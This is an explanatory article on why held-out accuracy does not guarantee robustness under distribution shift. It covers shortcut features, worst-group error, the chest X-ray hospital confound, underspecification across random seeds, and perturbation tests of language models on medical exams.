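# Why accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee robustness, and how far scaling trends can be relied on

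## What a test score measures and what can change after it

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its inputs differ from its training data, or when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Developers, however, usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples they set aside before training. A model may do well on those examples but much worse on data from a hospital, country or year that its training data left out. Statisticians studied this problem long before current AI systems existed. The growth of those systems has raised the question of whether more data and computing power will close this gap in accuracy without anyone having to solve the problem separately.

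### The test set and the assumption behind it

A model here is a function that takes an input x (an image, an email, a patient's record) and returns an answer y. Its developers collect examples with known answers and split them at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the model to minimise its average error on the training examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. The developers care about the error over the whole population that the examples came from, but they cannot observe that population, so they use the average over a sample instead. The score on the training set is no evidence of success, because a program that memorised every training example would score 100% but could only guess on new cases. Developers therefore keep the test set out of training and use it to measure the model's accuracy on examples it has not seen.

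The test score supports a conclusion about future cases only if we assume that the training examples, the test examples and the future cases are all drawn independently from one probability distribution, D. Data that come from the same source in the same way as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Splitting a sample at random does not make the assumption hold outside that sample. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have scored almost perfectly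 on a held-out portion of the same samples too. Age would have been a shortcut feature, a property of the input that predicts the answer in the training data but not everywhere the model is used. In real use, the test would have had little basis for distinguishing older men with the disease from healthy men of the same age.

Where the assumption does hold, the guarantee is strong and easy to derive. Each test example works like the toss of a coin whose unknown bias is the model's true accuracy. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the average of n such tosses can stray:

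P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000, t is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the true ID accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. This margin doesn't depend on the size of the model or the difficulty of the task, but halving it takes four times as many examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* notes that many popular test sets have about 10,000 examples, and that thousands of papers a year nonetheless present improvements of one point or less as important.

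The inequality also requires that nobody chose the model by looking at the test set. If researchers try twenty models on the same set, each with a 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one misleads is about 64% when the errors are independent. The risk is greater if they design later models in response to earlier scores. In practice the damage has been smaller than the theoretical worst case. Moritz Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that the ranking of image classifiers on one heavily reused dataset largely carries over to others, though the accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. He is less confident about language models because they train on text scraped from the internet. An evaluator can no longer tell whether a model's training data included something close to the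 test questions, and a weaker model may score higher simply because it trained on more material like the test.

### How far accuracy can fall elsewhere

Suppose the test was clean and the score is right. It then certifies performance on new samples from exactly the same distribution and nothing further, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, put it. For a second distribution D′ the general guarantee is

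|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′)

where acc is the model's accuracy and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The reason is short. "The model answers correctly" is itself an event, so its probability cannot differ between D and D′ by more than the largest difference there is.

If a model has 95% accuracy on D and D′ is at distance 0.3 from D, its accuracy on D′ may be anywhere from 65% to 100%. It is 65% when the change replaces 30% of the cases, all of which the model got right, with cases it gets wrong. If the replaced cases are instead chosen at random and the model fails on every new one, accuracy falls to 66.5%. The ID score can't be used to distinguish these outcomes from a harmless one. A distance of 0.3 is mild compared with the distance between two sources that never produce the same input,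 such as photographs and cartoons. Those are at distance 1, where the bound allows any accuracy.

A second difficulty is that nobody can measure d. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved an early version of the bound with two terms, one for the change in the inputs (twice the total variation distance between the input distributions) and one for the change in how inputs are labelled. They pointed out that the first term cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it is too strict because it counts differences that could not affect the error of any model of the kind in use. Their replacement counts only differences that such models can detect. It can be estimated without labels from the new source by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse the classifier does, the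 closer the two sources are.

But the improved bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen kind could reach on both sources. If that error is large, training on the old source cannot produce a good model for the new one. Estimating it requires labelled data from the new source, which the developer lacked. Theorists are still developing bounds of this kind. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks one for cases where the same input can carry different labels by chance, as happens with noisy records or hidden causes.

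All of these bounds describe the worst case. They allow large drops in accuracy but do not predict them. Miller and colleagues found that the accuracies of real models on old and new data often follow a nearly linear relation, which is far more regular than the bounds would suggest.

### What can change

Researchers classify distribution shifts, which are differences between a model's training data and the data it is used on, by which part of the distribution changes. The joint probability of inputs x and answers y can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and one factor can change while the other stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the main cases as formulas of this kind.

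In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), while the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so there is a rule that works for both, but the training photographs may also fit other rules that fail on cartoons.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while each class looks the same as before. The usual example is a disease whose prevalence changes while its symptoms stay constant. Accuracy can rise after such a shift even as positive results become much less reliable. In a clinic where half the visitors are ill, a test that detects 80% of ill people and clears 95% of healthy ones has an accuracy of 87.5%, and 94% of its positive results are right. In a population where one person in a hundred is ill,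 the same test's accuracy rises to about 95%, but only 14% of its positive results are right.

Concept shift changes p(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so the correct translation of the same sentence depends on where the reader lives. This is the hardest kind of shift to handle among those that leave the inputs unchanged. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case in which every cat is henceforth labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The images would look the same as before, so no model could detect the change from them. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that robustness to arbitrary changes in this relation is impossible. Any claim that a model is robust therefore needs to specify which changes it is robust to.

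Subpopulation shift changes the mix of groups within the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, gives the example of a model that classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If 90% of the test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the model's average accuracy would be 53%. If those proportions were reversed, it would be 35%, even though the model would treat each image the same way. Koh and colleagues therefore usually score such models by their accuracy on the worst-performing group. They also study a harder problem, in which the new group is missing from the training data. For example, a tumour detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and then tested on slides from another.

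Standard training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution than in distribution on all ten WILDS datasets, but a large drop was one of the criteria for including a dataset. Koh and colleagues also report shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as object recognition for driving in different locations. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can seriously reduce accuracy, but its selection criteria make it a poor guide to how often this happens.

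When an adversary chooses the inputs, there may be no fixed D′. A spam filter catches messages like those it was trained on, and senders then write messages that look different. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. High average accuracy gives little protection against a person who can search for such inputs. If a filter errs on one kind of message in a thousand, a sender who finds that kind can send nothing else. A milder version of this problem arises when people respond to a model's decisions. If a bank learned that borrowers who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and began to lend on that basis, applicants would start wearing Oxfords without any change in their finances.

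### Accuracy, robustness, reliability and calibration

Accuracy, robustness and reliability are different properties, though everyday speech treats them as the same. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on a stated dataset. Robustness is how well that share holds up under distribution shift or against deliberately chosen inputs. Reliability is how rarely, how consistently and how predictably a whole system fails in actual use. Engineers often express how rarely a system fails in nines, where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate.

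Two tumour detectors with 99% accuracy may differ a good deal in reliability. One might fail only on slides with a visible fold in the tissue, so staff can send those slides to a pathologist. The other might fail with no pattern anyone can find, so staff would have to check every slide or accept the errors.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without much skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Good calibration can still partly make up for limited accuracy, because it helps users judge when to rely on a model and when to overrule it. Like accuracy, calibration depends on the data, so a model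 can be well calibrated on familiar cases and overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

### The dispute over massive datasets

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021), argues that training on so much data that little remains unfamiliar had not solved the problem: "Leveraging existing massive datasets is not enough to ensure robustness". As evidence, it cites driving models that had learned from internet data and from petabytes of recordings made for the task, but were still not robust to rare situations on the road.

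Their example is the stop sign. Its fixed shape, colour and word should make it easy to recognise, but it may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. At other times the sign is clearly visible but the driver should ignore it, because a traffic officer is holding it upside down, or because it is printed on a shirt, mounted on an open gate or attached to a raised toll-booth arm. Each case is rare, and the list has no obvious end. Statisticians call this a long tail. An ordinary test set contains few such cases. If one image in 100,000 shows a stop sign on a shirt, a random test set of 10,000 images will contain no example of it about nine times in ten. A car that brakes for the shirt, or learns from it to discount real signs, could therefore score almost as well and still cause a crash.

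The claim concerns only the datasets that existed in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that a system becomes more robust the more experience it has with unusual situations, and they recommended deliberately collecting and simulating such situations. They held that systems must be more robust than humans in the long tail, and cited the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as rare events that groups of people handled badly.

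The opposing view is that models become more reliable as scale makes them more capable. One reason for this view is that fitted formulas called scaling laws can predict a model's loss (its average error by the measure used in training) or its score from its size, data or compute. Another is that with a broad enough training set, inputs that used to be OOD become ID. Miller and colleagues came close to this view when they concluded from their experiments that "improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well". But they said it was unclear whether raising ID performance is the only or best way to raise OOD performance. Their result is also about average accuracy on particular pairs of datasets, while the stop-sign argument is about errors too rare to noticeably change an average.

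Both camps can accept that more data and better models help. They disagree about whether the improvement extends to rare or deliberately chosen inputs, and whether it comes fast enough for uses where one failure in a thousand is too many.

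## Features that predict the answer in training data and fail elsewhere

How much additional data helps depends partly on which input features a model uses. Many researchers call a shortcut feature, such as age in the blood test for older men, a "spurious feature" and contrast it with a "core feature". In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define core features as those whose distribution within each class stays the same between training and use, and spurious features as those whose distribution within each class changes. Their standard example is a model that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it learned to associate camels with deserts. By this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to some later use, and nothing in the training photographs shows that the desert is the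 wrong feature to learn.

### Why training selects the better predictor

Empirical risk minimisation adjusts a model in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight (an adjustable number inside the model) would affect the average error on the training examples, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A feature that agrees with the label more often than not therefore tends to gain weight. The calculation does not include why the feature agrees with the label or whether it will continue to.

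Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common kinds of animal. In the training photographs, the animal's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time and the background does so 95% of the time. Within each kind of animal, the two cues err independently. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of photographs with each combination of right and wrong cues, both in the training data and in a new place where the background indicates the right label only half the time.

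| Background | Shape | Share in training data | Share in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 45% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 5% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 45% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

In the training data, the background and shape cues disagree in 14% of photographs, and the background is right in about two thirds of those. The best possible in-distribution classifier therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree. When they agree, both cues give the same answer, so the classifier always matches a rule that uses only the background. The background rule scores 95%, against 90% for a rule based on shape. In the new place, the background rule falls to 50%, which is chance level, while the shape rule stays at 90%.

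More photographs from the original source only bring the model closer to the background rule. Shape has about a 7% chance of looking like the better cue by luck in a sample of 100, and less than a one in 100,000 chance in a sample of 1,000. A larger test set from the same source doesn't help either, because the background rule is even more likely to score highest on it.

The model's confidence also becomes misleading. If the model is calibrated on the training data, its confidence in the answer predicted by the background is 68% when the cues disagree. In the new place, the cues disagree in half of all photographs, and the background predicts the right answer in only a tenth of those.

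*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves the same trade-off between a model's reliance on the spurious feature and its test loss in less artificial settings. Using that feature can improve in-distribution performance, so a developer who prevents the model from using it may have to accept a lower test score.

### Why models use shortcuts they do not need

In the example, the background adds information because shape is sometimes misleading. In many datasets, shape alone is enough to identify the object, yet models trained on them still use the background. One explanation is that gradient descent is biased toward simple features. Barsbey and colleagues use a dataset of this kind, in which a model has to tell moons from stars and each shape usually appears in its own part of the image. Position is easier to learn than shape, and it usually gives the right answer.

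Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether models rely on shortcuts only because shortcuts are simpler. They built tasks in which the core feature always predicted the correct class, a simple linear boundary on that feature separated the classes, and the shortcut was sometimes wrong. Models still relied on the shortcut, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two properties of the data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

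The geometric skew concerns how large the weights must be. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the sum gives the label. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data perfectly. Under certain conditions, long training leads towards the setting with the smallest norm (the overall size of the weights) that classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm needed to achieve that margin with core features alone, and found that it grew with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases.

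Now take a dataset in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier could fit all the animals by shape, which requires a large norm. Or it could put some weight on the background, which takes care of most of the animals, and use shape only to fit the few cows on sand and camels on grass. Fitting few examples takes much smaller weights, so the second solution is cheaper even though the first would also be perfect. If r is the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for all the data, and the background feature takes the values +1 and −1, the weight w on the background satisfies

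1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

For r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. If the classifier got an animal right with a margin of 1, flipping the background reduces that margin by at least 1.6 and makes the answer wrong. For r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so flipping the same animal's background reduces the margin by at most 0.22 and the answer stays right.

The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At first, every example counts about equally, so the weight on the background grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of training examples in which background and label match. At p = 0.95, this weight grows 90% as fast as the weight on an equally large feature that is always right. Later steps should remove the unneeded weight, but they get smaller as the fit improves. The background's influence relative to shape therefore declines only as 1/ln t, where t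 is training time. Halving the influence left after 1,000 units of time would take about 1,000,000 units.

To isolate the effect of how often a feature agrees with the label, Nagarajan and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and made two copies of each, one with a mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed. For a second training set, they repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new images and does not change the geometry of the data, yet neural networks trained on the second set relied more on the mark and were less robust when it changed. The proportion of counterexamples in the data therefore matters, as well as their presence.

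Nagarajan and colleagues also proved a converse, that linear models on these simple tasks do not rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent. They expect other kinds of failure in realistic tasks, and found one with photographs of cats and dogs. They tinted most of the training images blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted every test image green, a network's accuracy dropped by roughly 20% or more. They attribute this to a correlation, invisible to a human viewer, between the label and a difference between colour channels.

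How much a network relies on spurious features depends on how it is trained as well as on the data. Barsbey and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, meaning larger steps during training, reduced this reliance across a range of datasets and network designs.

### When larger models make it worse

A larger model can make more errors than a small one where a shortcut fails, even though it has more capacity to learn the core feature. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify whether celebrities in photographs had blonde hair. Blonde men were rare in the data, so apparent gender was a useful shortcut. To counteract it, they gave the rare groups extra weight in training, then measured the error rate on whichever group fared worst. The smallest network had a worst-group error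 of 25.6%. As they widened the network, its average error improved, but its worst-group error rose above 60%. They found the same pattern in a second dataset of land birds and water birds, where the background was the shortcut. The lowest worst-group error there was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models large enough to fit all the training data.

Their explanation is that large models can memorise exceptions, and that training favours solutions with little to memorise. In their main simulation, the shortcut was right for 2,700 of the 3,000 training examples, and the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise the other 300 examples. A model that makes the best use of the core features still gets about 16% of examples wrong because of the noise, so it has to memorise roughly 480. Training therefore favours the shortcut.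 If the two groups were equal in size, the shortcut would leave 1,500 examples to memorise, and training would clearly favour the core features.

A larger model thus did worse only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the core features. When the groups were equal in size, large models had lower worst-group error than all the smaller ones. Discarding data to equalize the groups had the same effect, but giving the rare groups extra weight did not, because a model that fits every training example perfectly has no errors left for the weights to act on. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in the celebrity data to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

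The result depends on the training method. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, repeated the comparison with ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which gives rare groups no extra weight. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. When the networks were pretrained on another, larger dataset, the bigger ones did better on two of the four tasks. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained language models improved both on average and on the worst group, but the gap between the two stayed the same. Size alone therefore neither creates nor removes reliance on a shortcut. The balance of the data mattered more in these experiments, though they all used networks that are very small by current standards.

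### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined a naturally occurring shortcut. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but in only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A neural network could therefore use an image's source to help predict pneumonia, without detecting any sign of the disease in the lungs.

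A network trained to tell which hospital an image came from correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Some images showed a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues scored their pneumonia detectors by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the combined score came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ranked patients only by source,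 without using the images, scored 0.861.

These comparisons could not rule out some other difference between the hospitals as the cause. So Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each of two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
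|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the detector scored on internal test data. Only the balanced version performed about equally well on internal and outside data. This is strong evidence that imbalance inflated the internal scores. The evidence that it also lowered performance on outside data is weaker, because the outside data, from Indiana, contained just 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals on the Indiana data overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced detector.

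Training a model for use in a single hospital would not have avoided the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

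Some shortcuts may even work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can identify the condition by detecting the tube. The model might pass a test at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

### Altered exam questions for language models

A language model that answers exam questions may also rely on cues other than their content. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions like those used to license doctors. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed for 68 questions that this was now the right choice. The facts of each case stayed the same, so a model that could work out the original answer should have been able to tell that it was missing.

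All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.7%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because the test-taker must rule out every remaining option instead of finding one that fits. The study had no human comparison group to show how much of the drop this added difficulty explains, and its sample was small.

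The models date from early 2025 or before, and no one appears to have published the same test on their successors, though researchers have run related tests on newer models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus but no Claude or Gemini model, on 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Lucky guesses can explain only part of the drop. If a model could answer some questions without the options and guessed at random among four options on the rest, a score of 82.3% would imply that it could answer about 76% unaided. The remaining 25 points of the drop must come from other help that options provide, such as letting a model identify an answer it could not produce, or from free-text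 answers that were reasonable but did not match the key.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also checked whether the models had memorised the questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed about a quarter of them. On average, models were only 7.4 points less accurate on the multiple-choice questions they could not reconstruct than on those they could, so memorised questions do not account for most of the score. The two models trained specially for medicine lost the most accuracy when the options were removed (40.0 and 37.6 points), which suggests that specialised training had made them more dependent on the multiple-choice format.

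*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, comes closer to the test by Bedi and colleagues. Its questions ask which action to take when a rule about a machine's condition is met. In one experiment, its developers reversed the comparisons in the rules, for example from "less than" to "greater than", so that the original action no longer followed. They also added "None of the above" as the only valid answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that answer 21% of the time and the original action 63% of the time. The experiment also covered two Mistral models, but no later Claude model.

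Adding irrelevant text to questions does less damage. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), it moved the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by about two points or less, although individual answers could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Misleading text had a much larger effect in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), cutting mean accuracy on medical questions from 71.1% to 38.0% across a group of models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of that drop may come from models taking account of what users tell them, which users generally want. Recent models can therefore ignore some kinds of irrelevant text, but their high exam scores still depend on how the questions are presented.

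### When varied data break the shortcut

One argument that scale will solve the problem is that shortcuts survive only in narrow datasets. If the training photographs show cows on beaches, in barns and on snow, grass no longer identifies a cow. The two-feature example partly supports this argument. If the developers add as many photographs from the new place as they had from the old one, the background agrees with the label 72.5% of the time in the combined data, less often than shape does. The best rule that ignores where a photograph was taken then follows shape and is 90% accurate in both places.

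But if the photographs reveal their source, a model can do even better by using the background for images from the old place, with 95% accuracy, and shape for images from the new one, with 90% accuracy. Empirical risk minimisation favours this rule because its average accuracy is 92.5%, but the model will still rely on the background in every future image that resembles the old source. The pooled X-rays had the same weakness. Adding a second hospital increased variety but also made the hospital itself a clue to the diagnosis.

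To break a shortcut, varied data must therefore contain enough cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the model must be unable to identify those cases from other cues. How many cases are enough depends on the core feature. In the example, it is enough for the background to agree with the label less than 90% of the time. But real animals are sometimes half hidden, and when their shape is unclear, the model will still rely on the background unless it agrees with the label only 50% of the time and so carries no information. The balanced X-ray cohort met this standard for the hospital cue, and the equal groups of Sagawa and colleagues met it for gender and background.

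Very large datasets may meet the conditions for many common shortcuts by chance, and they have raised OOD accuracy in practice. To meet those conditions on purpose, someone has to know what the shortcut is, and researchers found the inverted colours at Mount Sinai only by looking through the images by hand. The developer also has to accept a lower score on new data from the training sources. Of the five pneumonia detectors, the one with an AUC of 0.899 scored highest on new images from the training hospitals, and the balanced one scored lowest.

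## Models with equal scores that behave differently on new data

The five pneumonia detectors had different scores on internal data, so a developer could see that the models differed. Models with the same score can differ just as much. Two models that are each 95% accurate on in-distribution (ID) data may disagree on up to 10% of ID cases, and their scores don't limit how much they disagree on inputs that never appear in the ID data.

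### How a random seed can decide the outcome

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a paper they first released in 2020, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. If a developer accepts any model within a small margin ε of the best test score, the acceptable models form a set:

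{f : acc_D(f) ≥ best accuracy on D − ε}

Training produces one model from this set, and the random seed can affect which one. The seed is the number the training program uses to generate a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Developers rarely think about the seed because models trained with different seeds score about the same on the test set.

D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a standard epidemic model. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for L days. Early case numbers then grow at a rate of β − 1/L per day. This rate is 0.2 both for β = 0.3 and L = 10 and for β = 0.7 and L = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks of case counts equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βL, which is 30% for the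 first pair and under 5% for the second. A forecaster who fitted the model to early counts alone would get one of these peaks, or something in between, depending on where the fitting program started. Separately measuring how long patients stay infectious would show which pair is right.

Neural networks have millions of adjustable weights instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 runs was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by about half a point on the ordinary images and 11 points on the pixelated ones. The seed mattered less than the pixelation, which lowered accuracy in every run,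 but a developer could not use the ordinary scores to pick the runs that did better on pixelated images.

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test to reveal such differences. A stratified test computes accuracy separately for each subgroup, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data from another distribution, such as pixelated photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A contrastive test changes one aspect of an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For language models, they changed the gender of a pronoun to see how strongly a model associated occupations with men or women.

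The researchers found the problem in ordinary photographs, medical imaging, language processing, genetics, and the prediction of kidney injury from health records. The cause is particularly clear in genetics. People inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a risk score can use any one of several variants and perform about equally well in the population it was fitted to. In people of other ancestries, those variants occur together in different patterns, so the choice of variant affects how well the score performs.

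In an underspecified problem, some of the models with the best test score also work on new data. The developer can get one of these models without giving up ID accuracy, but needs further information to identify it. This differs from the trade-off in the previous section, where following the background gave the highest test score, so every well-trained model would have done it.

### Tumour detectors at an unfamiliar hospital

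Miller and colleagues found a much wider spread on Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset in which a model decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training and ID test patches come from the same 30 slides from three hospitals. The OOD test patches come from ten slides at another hospital, where staff stained and imaged the tissue differently. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

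Among detectors with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

Differences between seeds were not enough to explain this. Miller and colleagues rescaled ID and OOD accuracy and fitted a straight line to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. They then trained each model ten times and averaged the results, which should cancel much of the variation due to seeds.

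| Training | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| On the tissue images only | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| After pretraining on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

For models trained only on the tissue images, averaging made almost no difference, so most of the unexplained variation must come from things that stay the same from run to run, such as the design of the network. Training length also matters. When Miller and colleagues stopped each run according to its accuracy on held-out ID data, the averaged R² rose from 0.39 to 0.77, though they could not explain why.

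Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the ID score more informative. The random colour changes helped much more, because Miller and colleagues designed them to imitate the differences in appearance between hospitals. They also considerably raised average accuracy at the new hospital, though individual runs still varied a good deal. Like deliberately removing a shortcut, this remedy requires the developer to know beforehand what will change.

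Some of the spread may come from the small number of slides in the test. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches, and if they were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner. In the extreme case where a model gets all the patches on a slide right or all of them wrong, the effective sample is ten slides and the margin is 43 points. Miller and colleagues tested a similar effect by filling a test set with altered copies of a few photographs of cats and aeroplanes. With only one or two originals per class, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy very poorly, and the fit became much better with 100 or more. A detector that failed on these ten slides could have a quite different average accuracy over many slides from that hospital.

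Models can also score equally because the in-distribution test is flawed. An early version of a WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs divided the images from each camera at random between training and test sets. Automatic cameras take pictures in bursts, so the test set contained near-copies of training images. Pretrained models all scored highly on this test set, but their accuracy varied widely on images from new cameras. The two sets of scores were much more closely related in a later version that split the images by date.

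More recent work also found large differences between models with equal scores, and a possible way to detect them without OOD data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with five designs and many combinations of training settings. Models with nearly identical ID accuracy differed markedly in how useful their internal features were for recognising new classes of object. For each class, the researchers examined the cloud of points that a network's second-to-last layer produces for the images of that class. Models whose clouds spread in fewer of the directions relevant to classification tended to do worse on the new classes, and this measure predicted performance on those classes far better than ID accuracy did.

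They then applied it to 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have higher ID accuracy, but where the older weights scored higher on the geometric measures, they also did better on the new data. However, recognising new classes is a different task from recognising the same tumours at a new hospital, and Chou and colleagues do not show that the measure would have identified the good detectors in Camelyon17.

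### Whether one OOD test is enough

A developer who has data from a new source can test the candidate models on it and keep the best one. This is a sound way to choose a model for use on that source. But the test is evidence of general robustness only if success on one out-of-distribution dataset predicts success on others.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this for language models. They chose the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has many datasets with different kinds of sentence. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset and then tested them on seven others. The table gives the mean accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset. Guessing gives 50%.

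| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
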